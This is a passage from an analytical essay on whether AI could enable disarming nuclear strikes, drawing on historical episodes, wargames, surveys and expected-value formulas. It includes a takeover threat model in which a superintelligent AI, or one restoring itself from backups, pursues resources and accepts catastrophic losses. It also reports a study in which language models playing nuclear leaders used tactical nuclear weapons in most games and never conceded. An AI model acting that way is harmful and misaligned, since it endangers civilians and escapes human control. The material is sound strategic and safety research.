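AI might overcome part of this problem through better simulation. It could run millions of simulated attacks, find combinations of failures that human planners had missed, and show which components most needed real tests. The attacker could then fly the missiles, check the sensors and debug the software separately. Fearon accepts that AI might improve such models, but thinks nobody could easily tell whether their forecasts had become more accurate or were highly misleading, because there would be no real events to compare them with.

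Simulation is most useful for equipment the attacker owns. A navy that has launched the same missile many times can measure how often it works and use that figure in the simulation. The simulation is much less reliable about the rival. If it includes 50 decoys and the rival has 300, running it a million times will not correct the error.

Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, note that there are no real data from a nuclear exchange with which to train an AI system, though wargames and exercises could help, and human planners have the same handicap. They also warn that an adversary can corrupt the data, including by deliberately setting a false precedent. For example, missile crews might hide in forests during every exercise for ten years and then use warehouses in a war. A program trained on those exercises would predict the hiding places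 accurately in peacetime but fail in the war.

Some kinds of attack would depend less on forecasts. If Aschenbrenner's mouse-sized drones could reach a rival's launchers and report back, the attacker could count how many drones were in position before ordering the sabotage. It would still not know about any launcher the drones had missed, but it would no longer have to predict missile flight times or guess where each truck would go next. Fearon's argument is therefore strongest against a missile attack, the kind states could attempt today, and weaker when the attacker can check most of the steps and call off the attack if something has gone wrong.

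Leaders could still feel sure of an ability that had never been tested. The lack of testing limits how much confidence the evidence can justify, but people often trust machines more than the evidence warrants. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes three stages that people's trust in a new technology often goes through. They first expect too much of it, then trust it too little after it disappoints them, and finally learn from experience what it can do. Overconfidence in the first stage can produce automation bias, in which people let a machine's judgment replace their own. In 2003, for example, American Patriot missile crews fired on friendly aircraft because they trusted a system that had misidentified the planes. Leaders would have no experience of disarming strikes to correct their first impression,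 so they might never get past the first stage.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* describes an experimental wargame in which 580 players in 115 teams managed a crisis. The scenarios differed only in whether a team could hack its opponent's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. Access to a hack made teams overconfident, which encouraged nuclear alerts and aggressive attacks on the other side's nuclear forces. Players in a game risk nothing, so the result doesn't show that a president would behave the same way. But it is a reason to doubt that uncertainty about an untested weapon will automatically make people cautious.

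AI's success in ordinary tasks may add to the overconfidence. When Geist and Lohn asked experts whether people would let a computer influence decisions about nuclear war, the younger ones generally seemed more comfortable with the idea. Geist and Lohn warned that AI's success at jobs such as planning routes could lead people to trust it in a nuclear crisis without good reason. If so, better AI could raise a leader's confidence in a disarming strike faster than it raised the chance of success.

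### What the rival believes

In May and June 2017, RAND held three workshops, with 16, 19 and 15 participants, on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. At the second, in San Francisco, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could enable a state to track and target its rival's retaliatory forces. Another group disagreed. It thought that adversaries could fool most kinds of machine learning, so states could keep their launchers hidden. This group included a leading expert on generative adversarial networks, in which two AI programs compete so that one learns to make increasingly convincing fakes.

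Nuclear specialists were therefore more ready to believe in the threat than a group with more expertise in deceiving AI. Two small groups can't show that this is generally true, but governments get much of their advice about deterrence from nuclear specialists.

Geist and Lohn concluded that an AI tracking system could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous even if it did not work, as long as rivals thought it did. They added that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already worked. One reason is that a state facing a nearly effective system still has weapons it can fire and fears it may soon lose them.

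The workshops gathered opinions and did not test how governments form beliefs. Geist and Lohn also thought their participants were more interested in AI safety than most people in their fields. Still, the conclusion fits an old observation they quote from the British politician Denis Healey, that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians but it took 95 percent to reassure the Europeans. The Russians and the Europeans, like an attacker and its rival, needed very different levels of confidence in the same event.

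Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that peace depends less on how close a state is to very advanced AI than on what leaders believe about it. He concludes that a country that is ahead should avoid overselling AI's military potential to an insecure rival. He admits that the US government has limited influence here, because AI companies have strong incentives to make large claims that attract investors.

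Scholars also disagree in public about what AI can already do. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, writes that AI combined with drones, hacked phones and space sensors provides a new ability to track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. Sanchez, in a study published the same year, was far more skeptical about submarines. A Chinese official who read Bracken would worry much more than one who read Sanchez. Beijing also has spies, satellites and its own engineers, but they may not be able to settle the question.

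Sarah Kreps, another contributor, argues that this uncertainty is the main danger. Inspectors can count missiles, but progress in AI is hidden in data, software and private computing centers. States tend to assume the worst when they cannot tell what a rival has. Kreps therefore thinks that a faster race toward artificial general intelligence could be safer than a slow one if governments can follow one another's progress through published test results and measures of computing power. AI might then help leaders simulate how a rival would interpret their actions. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the same collection that fierce competition leads companies and countries to neglect safety, so a faster race would bring its own dangers.

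Even if Kreps is right about AI in general, openness of this kind would reveal little about a disarming capability. A test score may show that an AI system reasons well, but not whether the US Navy has used it to find submarines. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that rivals could see a large network of undersea sensors or a new missile shield, but might not notice if the United States began using AI to analyze intelligence it already collected. They would find it just as hard to confirm that the United States had not. A government could therefore miss a rival's breakthrough or fear one that had not happened.

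### Revealing the capability or hiding it

The choice Pimpale describes between a covert and a public approach arises with any weapon or sensor that depends on secrecy. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) study the general tradeoff between hiding a capability, which brings no influence in peacetime, and revealing it, which invites countermeasures.

Most earlier scholars thought states had few reasons to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long argue that this view needs to be qualified for long peacetime rivalries. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they might be able to duplicate it and if the adversary may be unable to respond.

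Given these two conditions, a state might reveal some uses of AI and hide others. A method that detects the noise of existing submarine hulls would be relatively safe to reveal, because the rival might need ten years to build quieter boats. A program that recognizes missile trucks in satellite images would be better to hide, since crews could cover the roads with netting much sooner. AI also affects whether a state can replace what it reveals. If its AI could find a new flaw in the rival's computer networks every week, the state could reveal one and still have others to use.

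Cyber capabilities are usually the hardest to reveal, because a state that describes how it would hack a rival's network helps the rival repair it. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Lindsay and Gartzke contrast them with nuclear missiles, which a state can advertise openly because knowing about them doesn't make them much easier to stop. They conclude that cyber operations are better used than threatened, while the opposite is true of nuclear weapons.

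Suppose a state has secretly disabled most of its rival's launch system and then demands a concession. Both stand firm, because the state thinks its rival can no longer retaliate and the rival thinks its weapons still work. If the state explained why the rival should back down, the rival would repair the system. An early version of the article, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), argues that hacking nuclear command systems can undermine deterrence in such a crisis and make war more likely. A paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) adds that such hacking gives states rational incentives to misrepresent the balance of power.

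A state could try to reveal the result without revealing the method. For example, it might send its rival a list of where the rival's mobile launchers had been at noon the previous day. If the list was accurate, the rival would have to take it seriously. But the list would prove only that the state could find the launchers on an ordinary day, not that it could destroy them or stop the rival's submarines. The rival would also check the list against its own records, see which launchers were missing from it and try to work out what their crews had done differently.

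Other proposals would have a state reveal only part of what it has. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that a state could make its cyber threats more believable by selectively disclosing an individual capability, though it would then lose that capability. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes using partial information to make competitors spend money on defenses against something they only partly understand. This may work well with aircraft or radar, but with nuclear forces the rival might respond by building more warheads or preparing to fire them sooner, which could leave the disclosing state in greater danger.

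### How fear changes a rival's forces

Russia has already changed its forces partly because of what it thought American technology might do. According to Geist and Lohn, Moscow believed around 2000 that mobile missiles would keep its deterrent safe and planned to scrap its large silo missiles. It seems to have changed its mind because it grew more worried about whether the mobile missiles would survive, and it developed a large new silo missile called Sarmat. It did this although nobody had shown that the United States could find all of Russia's mobile launchers. An attack would probably destroy a Sarmat in its silo, so Russia mainly depends on firing it while the attack is under way. Geist and Lohn infer Russia's motives from its weapons and from debates among its military writers, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

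A rival's fear can thus make the original state less safe. Each Sarmat missile carries several warheads, which makes it useful for a first strike and a tempting target for one. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that other ways of protecting a deterrent make accidents more likely. A faster missile truck is more likely to crash. Commanders who communicate less to avoid interception may be slower to learn that an alarm was false. Letting lower-ranking officers order a launch gives more people the chance to make a fatal mistake.

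Launch on warning protects missiles from a disarming strike but makes them dependent on the warning system. In 1983 a Soviet system falsely reported an American attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead of passing the warning on. A government that expects an attack may allow less time for such a judgment.

A false belief about the danger of a disarming attack can lead a government to adopt launch on warning even if the real danger has not changed. Suppose launch on warning would prevent a disarming attack but add a 1 in 1,000 chance of accidental nuclear war each year. If the government puts the yearly chance of a disarming attack at 1 in 10,000, the posture creates ten times as much danger as it removes. If exaggerated reports about AI raise that estimate to 1 in 100, the posture seems to remove ten times as much danger as it creates. These figures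 are invented, and no government could measure the risks so exactly.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts more broadly that the more confident states are that they can retaliate, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that could speed up escalation. It suggests that North Korea and Pakistan may be more tempted by automation than states with secure forces. The article acknowledges that there is very little evidence yet, but the wargame lends some support to one part of the argument. Teams that learned of weaknesses in their own command systems thought they could fix them by automating launches or delegating the decision to lower-level commanders. Their confidence in these solutions increased the danger of accidental or inadvertent nuclear use.

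AI could also make warning systems more reliable, which Geist and Lohn suggest would make it easier to guard against a surprise attack while avoiding false alarms. They expect the greatest danger soon after AI makes a new capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. A warning system could later become more trustworthy through peacetime use, because it gets real data from satellites and radars every day, but a plan for a disarming strike would not improve in this way.

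### Attacking before the rival is ready

A government that expects its deterrent to fail might attack while the deterrent still works. It could launch nuclear weapons because it thinks an attack is about to begin, or it could try to stop the rival's AI program years earlier. Geist and Lohn discuss the first danger. In their model, covering one mobile launcher takes three large warheads from a submarine missile with a ten-minute flight time, but only one or two warheads on accurate cruise missiles fired from close by. An attacker would therefore want its forces near the rival's territory. The rival might see those forces arrive and conclude that it had to use its own weapons or lose them.

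A state that fears it will later lose its deterrent is most likely to launch first during an existing crisis. Outside a crisis, launching first would invite immediate destruction to avoid a danger that might never come. Fearon also considers a premeditated first strike unlikely and worries more about each side fearing the other's attack during a crisis or the early stages of a war.

Stopping a rival's AI program earlier would take much less force. Such an attack is preventive, meaning it aims to weaken an adversary before an expected threat develops. Mueller lists data centers, chip factories, power supplies and researchers as possible targets, and missiles, hacking, sabotage and assassination as means. The leading state's rival might attack if it expects waiting to be worse, even before that state is close to a disarming capability. Mueller compares the danger to Japan in 1941, when desperation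 led the government into a disastrous war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

Mueller also gives reasons why a preventive attack may not happen. China might prefer to let American companies make the breakthroughs, then steal or copy them and use them better. The American AI industry is large and spread out, so crippling it would take a major attack that Washington could easily trace, and leaders generally avoid wars with obviously enormous costs. Small, deniable acts of sabotage are harder to deter because the victim may not know whom to punish. They would probably do less damage, but could escalate. An exaggerated belief in AI's military power is therefore more likely to lead to sabotage than directly to nuclear war.

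### Making a rival's lead less frightening

Agreements about visible forces could calm some of these fears without inspections of AI software. Geist and Lohn suggest that states could agree to keep weapons suited to a disarming strike a certain distance from each other's mobile launchers, and verify that they had done so. An attacker's weapons would then take longer to arrive, and its preparations would be easier to notice. Such an agreement would work less well against submarines that can approach a coast unseen, and not at all against hacking.

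*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) addresses the belief that the first country to develop artificial general intelligence will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A country that holds this belief has a strong reason to attack before it loses the race. The RAND proposal, published in April, would prepare the United States to withstand a period in which another country was ahead, by making the US AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons quickly. Frelinger and Mueller say their plan is not a strategy for winning the race or slowing it down.

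They draw on developments that stabilized the Cold War. In nuclear planning, a state that can "ride out" an attack has forces that will survive it, so its leaders don't have to launch on an uncertain warning. Likewise, a country that can survive a rival's lead in AI doesn't have to sabotage the rival's data centers. Rideout differs from "mutual assured AI malfunction", a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang under which states would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects. That system requires AI projects to remain vulnerable, while Rideout would protect them.

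The Rideout strategy would mainly reduce American fear. China would still have to decide whether a better-protected American AI industry made the United States more or less threatening. Mueller argued in 2025 that most measures for protecting an AI industry add little offensive power, so they should alarm a rival less than new weapons would. But protection also removes the rival's option of sabotage. If Beijing thought the United States was close to being able to disarm China, the prospect of losing that option might be a reason to attack before the protection was complete.

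The strategy also depends on defenders being able to respond fast enough. If new weapons take a decade to build and the leading state's AI produces a serious threat within two years, a resilient AI industry will not preserve the deterrent. The United States could promise to endure a rival's lead, but its own leaders would have reason to believe the promise only if countermeasures could be ready in time.

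## Being willing to strike

Leaders deciding whether to order a disarming strike would have to weigh the odds of success, what they could gain, the harm retaliation would do to them and what might happen if they waited.

### The odds a leader would need

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple condition for a nuclear first strike to break even. The strike succeeds with probability π and brings the attacker a prize worth V. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker D. The attacker pays a further cost, I, in either case. The strike breaks even when:

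πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0

The zero is the value of not attacking. Tan reasons that a state in a nuclear standoff survives by waiting and keeps what it has. Tan contrasts this with a race for artificial general intelligence that shared danger would not slow.

Leaders in a crisis may think waiting is much better or much worse than that. If W is the value of waiting, the condition becomes πV − (1 − π)D − I = W. Solving for π gives the chance of success above which a leader would strike:

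π = (D + I + W) / (V + D)

This assumes a leader who maximizes expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In the table, V is 1 and I is 0.

| Loss if the strike fails (D) | Value of waiting (W) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 90% |
| 99 | 0 | 99% |
| 9 | −4 | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 100% |

In the first row, the loss from a failed strike would be nine times the gain from a successful one. The president in the earlier example, who put the odds of success at about 91 percent after allowing for a faulty planning model, would strike in the first row but not in the second. In the last row, the leaders value peace as much as the prize, so even a strike that was certain to succeed would leave them no better off.

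No government could measure these quantities reliably, and the formula treats every strike as either a complete success or a complete failure. The formula is useful for showing how much a change in one quantity matters when the others stay the same.

### Fear of a closing window

The third row describes leaders who would attack even though they thought retaliation was as likely as not. They would attack because they expected something terrible if they waited, such as a rival's first strike or the permanent loss of their own deterrent.

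The threshold falls that far only if the leaders are very afraid of waiting. Suppose waiting has a probability r of ending in a disaster as bad as a failed strike, and otherwise changes nothing. W is then −rD. For W to be −4 when D is 9, the leaders must put the chance of disaster at about 44 percent. If they put it at 10 percent, they would still need an 81 percent chance of success.

When D is much larger than V, the threshold is close to 1 − r, and the size of the prize hardly matters. The leaders strike if they think the chance that the attack fails is lower than the chance that waiting ends in disaster. A government could therefore start a nuclear war without expecting to gain anything from it.

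Both the stronger and the weaker state can have reason to strike before it is too late. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines that the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. The United States would have been tempted to strike before Soviet forces became more varied, and the Soviet Union would have been tempted to attack first. According to the essay, this situation never arose because weapons developed slowly.

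A large lead in AI could tempt a state to strike, but a state that expected its lead to keep growing would have less reason to hurry, since its odds of success would improve with time. The temptation would be greatest when the lead was large and about to shrink. Leaders who wait can also protect their forces, negotiate or discover that they were wrong about the danger. If they compare an attack only with doing nothing, they will underestimate the value of waiting.

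### The American monopoly

From August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, no country could have answered an American nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack, but moral restraint was only one of several possible reasons.

It was doubtful that the United States would gain much by attacking the Soviet Union, because it had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people, but concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. American leaders also didn't think they were about to lose their nuclear monopoly. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

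The Soviet test drew attention to the window, and public calls for preventive war followed. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to secure peace, and the Truman administration disowned it. A few days later the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week.

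That year's main policy paper, NSC-68, predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, although "many would doubt it was a 'just war'" (quoted in Schwartz 2024). It expected such doubts to be more common abroad, particularly in Western Europe. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a memo whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. His administration formally rejected preventive war within two years.

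The officials who rejected a preventive attack on the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly had moral reasons, but they also wanted to keep their allies and feared the Soviet army. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence about what a state would do if it could win quickly and safely.

### The Berlin first-strike study

In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded a German peace treaty by December that would make West Berlin a neutral "free city". American plans for defending access to the city began with small ground operations, and officials had to consider what would follow if those failed. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on McGeorge Bundy's White House staff, thought the existing nuclear war plan was the wrong response. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, Kaysen (1961) asked whether the president would really order that plan after Soviet forces had turned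 back three divisions at the German border.

Kaysen sketched a much smaller surprise attack on Soviet bomber bases and missile sites.

| | Existing war plan | Kaysen's first raid |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and missiles | About 2,300 | 55 bombers, of which 41 had to reach their targets |
| Aim points | 1,077 | 62, with 26 more to follow |
| Soviet deaths | 37 to 54 percent of the population | Under 1 million, probably not much over 500,000 |
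| American casualties | At least 16 million | 5 to 13 million deaths if a few megatons hit cities |

The bombers would cross the Soviet border at many points, fly low to avoid radar and drop their first bombs within 15 minutes of one another. The United States would keep a large force in reserve and tell Khrushchev that it would spare Soviet cities if he spared American ones. Kaysen hoped that keeping Soviet deaths low would also weaken the urge for revenge.

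This plan was far from sure to prevent retaliation. Kaysen gave it only "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success", and warned that there might be more missile sites than expected and that submarines might already be at sea. Even a few surviving high-yield weapons could practically wipe out New York and Chicago.

Kaysen defended the idea by pointing out that the alternative to the raid might be the existing war plan rather than peace. Suppose leaders counted only American deaths and expected none if the raid succeeded, 13 million if it failed and 16 million in a general war. If they were certain that general war was coming, even a failed raid would be better than waiting. If they put the chance of general war at 10 percent, the raid would need about an 88 percent chance of success to be the better choice. These figures are favorable to the raid, because early detection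 could have let Moscow launch most of its bombers and kill far more than 13 million people. But the example shows that whether the raid looked sensible or reckless could depend on how likely leaders thought general war was.

Kennedy learned of the proposal in September. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) describes a meeting the next day at which General Thomas Power, the commander of the bomber force, advised striking first if general nuclear war was inevitable and the United States had located the key Soviet targets. The record shows no comment from Kennedy on this advice, but he asked how quickly the Soviets could launch their missiles. The answer was 5 to 10 minutes if the missiles were fueled and the crews on alert, but up to three hours on routine standby.

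In October, General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the existing plan and tacitly rejected Kaysen's limited option. Khrushchev dropped the deadline that month, so Kennedy never had to choose. By then the balance looked even more favorable to Washington. According to The American Prospect, a new intelligence estimate found only four Soviet intercontinental missiles in place, compared with 185 American ones.

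Burr writes that Kennedy was more interested in ways to avoid using nuclear weapons than in the first-strike plan. According to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), he had remarked in July, after a briefing on the likely deaths in a nuclear war, "And we call ourselves the human race." The episode is good evidence that serious officials will plan a strike without expecting to escape retaliation, but we can infer little from it about whether a president would order one.

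### The nuclear taboo

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that leaders have come to see the first use of nuclear weapons as so wrong that it amounts to a taboo, and that this taboo, as distinct from fear of retaliation, has helped prevent nuclear war.

This moral burden is part of I in the formula, because the attacker bears it even if the strike works. If V is 1, D is 9 and waiting is worth 0, an I of 1 raises the chance of success needed for a strike to be worthwhile from 90 to 100 percent. Leaders who thought the killing was as bad as the prize was good would therefore have no reason to strike, however strong their forces were. If they feared waiting enough to lower its value, W, to −4, they would need only a 60 percent chance.

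If people regard an act as taboo, changing its costs and benefits should not easily change their minds about whether it is wrong, according to Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011). *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) used this reasoning to test whether Americans regard nuclear use as taboo. Participants read a mock news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, and the researchers varied how likely nuclear and conventional strikes were to destroy it. When the two were equally likely to work, fewer than one in five participants preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike had a 90 percent chance and the conventional one had a 45 percent chance, about half did. Most opponents of nuclear use seemed mainly worried about setting a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States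 or its allies.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports newer experiments with 2,957 American adults, who read about a ground war with Iran that the United States expected to win. They chose between continuing the war and ending it with a nuclear attack on an Iranian city. When the story did not mention future American troop deaths, 13.8 percent chose a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. When it predicted 40,000 troop deaths, 50 percent did. More than a fifth of participants preferred a nuclear strike even when 100 troops were at risk.

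These results are strong evidence against a nuclear taboo among the American public. They are weaker evidence about disarming a nuclear rival, because the target in each case could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The same limit applies to experiments in the United States and India described in Lawfare, which found between 37 and 54 percent support for nuclear use. With D close to zero, the surveys mostly measure moral and political resistance. That resistance was often enough to lead people to reject a nuclear strike, and about 70 percent of all choices in the Iran experiments were to continue the ground war.

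Tannenwald's argument is also mainly about governments, and an online participant doesn't have to live with the decision. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in the journal International Organization, calls the experimental evidence impressive but contested, and criticizes the theory behind it. Still, in the Iran experiments, people with strongly punitive views on domestic matters, such as the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to choose the strike as those with the least punitive views, a difference that an average conceals. This could be dangerous in a country where one person can order a launch, because that person's character may matter more than public opinion.

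### Weapons that kill fewer people

The American war plan of the early 1960s would have killed an estimated 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). The plan targeted China even if it stayed out of the war. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the time, writes in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* that the Joint Chiefs' own figures implied roughly 600 million deaths, including deaths from fallout in allied and neutral countries.

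Pimpale argues that better weapons could remove much of this moral barrier. If missiles landed within a few meters of their targets, an attacker could use very small warheads that produced little or no fallout. Pimpale estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and calls the lower toll "well within the range of wars nations are willing to start".

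The Iran experiments give this argument partial support. Half of the participants considered a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other half considered one that would kill 2 million. The number of civilian deaths made little difference to support when predicted troop losses were small, but when 40,000 troops were at risk, 50 percent supported the less deadly strike and 36 percent supported the deadlier one. Lower civilian casualties therefore seemed to make people more willing to strike mainly when they thought a lot was at stake, as leaders considering a disarming strike would.

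Support also depended on which strike participants saw first. When those who had first considered only the strike that would kill 2 million later saw both strikes side by side, overall support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40.0 percent, and most supporters chose the smaller strike. Among participants who had started with the smaller strike, adding the deadlier one barely changed overall support, from 31.6 to 32.2 percent. A president who had just heard a plan to kill millions might likewise find a "limited" one easier to accept. Kaysen introduced the 1961 raid as a search for something "less frightful" than the existing plan.

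Both strikes in the experiment would kill more people than Pimpale expects, so support for a less deadly attack might be even higher. But a small nuclear strike would set much the same precedent as a large one, and precedent was the main objection Press and colleagues found. Lower casualties also would not reduce retaliation. If smaller warheads cut the moral cost I from 1 to 0.1, with D still at 9 and W at 0, the required chance of success would fall only from 100 to 91 percent, so an attack would become conceivable but would still have to be very likely to work.

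### Why a dominant state might hold back

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considered why a human organization with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it to take over the world. People usually value each additional gain less than the one before. Few would bet everything they own on a coin toss to double it, and few governments would risk all their territory for a one-in-ten chance of getting ten times as much. For leaders who think this way, V is small compared with D.

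Some leaders don't weigh outcomes in this way. They may instead follow a rule, such as never starting a war, even when breaking it would benefit them. Bostrom also thought an organization might hold back because it didn't recognize its advantage or trust its plan. Its members would have to cooperate, and some might fear that a faction would seize the new power for itself. A takeover would have other drawbacks, including harm to people the leaders cared about.

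Most of these reasons explain why a secure state might pass up an advantage. They would restrain a frightened government less, because its leaders would be trying to keep what they already had. A state with a large and growing lead in AI should usually be closer to secure than frightened. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that the United States might not need to defeat Russia militarily if it could outgrow it, which would make waiting more attractive.

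Bostrom doubted that the same reasons would restrain a superintelligent AI as well as they restrain people. An AI could have a goal that more resources would always help it achieve. It might also act as a single agent, without rival factions.

### Actors that mind damage less

An actor that cares more about who controls the distant future than about today's cities would accept worse odds. If an actor values lasting control (V) at 1 and the loss of its cities (D) at 9, it needs a 90 percent chance of success to strike. If it regards that loss as a temporary setback and sets D at 1, it needs only 50 percent. If it also raises V to 9, it needs 10 percent, so it would strike with a much smaller technological lead.

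This is the logic behind the earlier suggestion that an AI able to restore itself from backups could tolerate enormous losses. In the same exchange, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* extends it to human governments. Governments have practical reasons to protect civilians, because civilians work in factories and serve in armies. If machines did those jobs, leaders who were themselves safe could more easily risk civilian lives for strategic gain. The concern is less that such leaders would deliberately start a nuclear war than that they would take more risks, for instance by seizing resources or bargaining under the threat of war.

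Both arguments depend on how much would survive retaliation. An AI that survived only as backup copies could not control anything without electricity, working chips, and machines or people to make repairs. Its losses would be temporary only if enough of an automated economy survived to rebuild the rest, and no such economy exists today. Many leaders also value their citizens' lives for reasons other than the citizens' usefulness.

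### Simulated crises between AI models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied how language models behave when they play the leaders of nuclear powers. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 crisis games against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

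At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Full-scale nuclear war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, in a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the accident rule turned into full-scale war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained and lost all four of its matches against other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. The formula would predict this change if the approaching deadline made waiting equivalent to defeat. The results also suggest that a model's restraint in a test without a deadline is poor evidence of what it would do if it thought time was running out.

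The games are much weaker evidence about how often a real AI would use nuclear weapons. There were only 21, all three models are now out of date, and Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial. The deadlines were part of different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of its storyline. In every game about a rising power and a declining one, models argued that they had to act before their chance disappeared, but at least one model's instructions included the statement that the opportunity might not come again. The models also had no cities to lose, and a real government would have to give an AI control of its weapons before the AI's willingness to use them could start a war.

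## Gaining political advantage from the ability

In 1974 Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state and national security adviser, asked in Moscow, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" He went on, "What do you do with it?" Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger's Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control* attributes his exasperation to Senator Henry Jackson and other critics, who complained that Soviet missiles could carry heavier payloads than American ones. Kissinger was defending an arms agreement that left this difference in place.

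Five years later, out of office, Kissinger gave something close to an answer in testimony published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979). He said that for about 25 years after the Second World War, the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union or at least limited its retaliation to a tolerable level, and that this ability had helped protect countries within reach of Soviet armies. He thought the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba had stayed contained because Moscow considered the risk of pushing further far too great. He also expected the Soviet Union to be able to destroy America's Minuteman missiles by 1982. He considered such an attack improbable but feared that the ability might lead Soviet leaders to take more risks in regional conflicts.

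In *The Detente Dilemma*, a memoir extract, Kissinger (1982) wrote that no president had come close to using strategic nuclear weapons in any postwar crisis. If he was right about both this and Soviet restraint, fear restrained Soviet leaders from acting even though American leaders were never close to doing what they feared. That is possible, but it makes the advantage hard to measure. Kissinger's statements also suited what he wanted at the time, which was an arms agreement in 1974 and more military spending in 1979.

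### What a threat needs

To gain something by threatening a rival, a state must make a demand the rival can meet and a threat the rival believes. It must also convince the rival that giving in will be safe, and the gain must be worth the risk that the threat fails. Strategists use the term compellence for threats meant to make a rival act or undo something it has already done. They usually consider compellence harder than deterrence because the target has to give something up in public, whereas a deterred state can claim it never planned to attack.

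Assurance is the part that writers on AI most often leave out. Suppose a target would lose L in an attack and c by complying. It puts the chance of an attack at q if it refuses and at a if it complies. Complying is the better choice when c + aL is less than qL, or:

c < (q − a)L

If L is 100, q is 0.3 and a is 0, the target should accept any demand that costs it less than 30. If it thinks there is a 25 percent chance of an attack even after it complies, it should accept only demands that cost less than 5, even though the threat is just as believable.

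An ability to disarm the target raises q, because the attacker has less to fear from carrying out the threat. It can raise a for the same reason, so a state that nobody could punish would struggle to make its promises believable. The problem is worst when the attacker demands the target's nuclear weapons, since handing them over makes a later attack safer for the attacker. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear program in 2003, and in 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's government said publicly that Libya had been tricked.

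### Whether superiority wins crises

The Carnegie Endowment (2023) summarizes the usual argument that a larger arsenal gives a state bargaining power. The weaker state knows it would fare worse in a nuclear war, so it has more reason to back down before a crisis gets that far. The stronger state only has to expect to suffer less than its rival, even if it can't disarm it.

Two studies published in the same journal in January 2013 tested ideas of this kind and came to opposite conclusions. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) examined crises between nuclear states and found that the state with more warheads was more likely to win. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) examined compellent threats, including many by states without nuclear weapons. A commentary by CNAS (2014), a Washington think tank, called these two of the most widely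 discussed statistical studies of the subject.

| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 52 pairings of states from 20 crises, 1945 to 2001 | About 200 compellent threats, 1918 to 2001 |
| Main comparison | Nuclear states with larger and smaller arsenals | States with and without nuclear weapons |
| Success | A state achieves its basic goals in the crisis | The target gives in to the demand |
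| Result | The state with the larger arsenal wins more often | Threats by nuclear states are no more likely to succeed |

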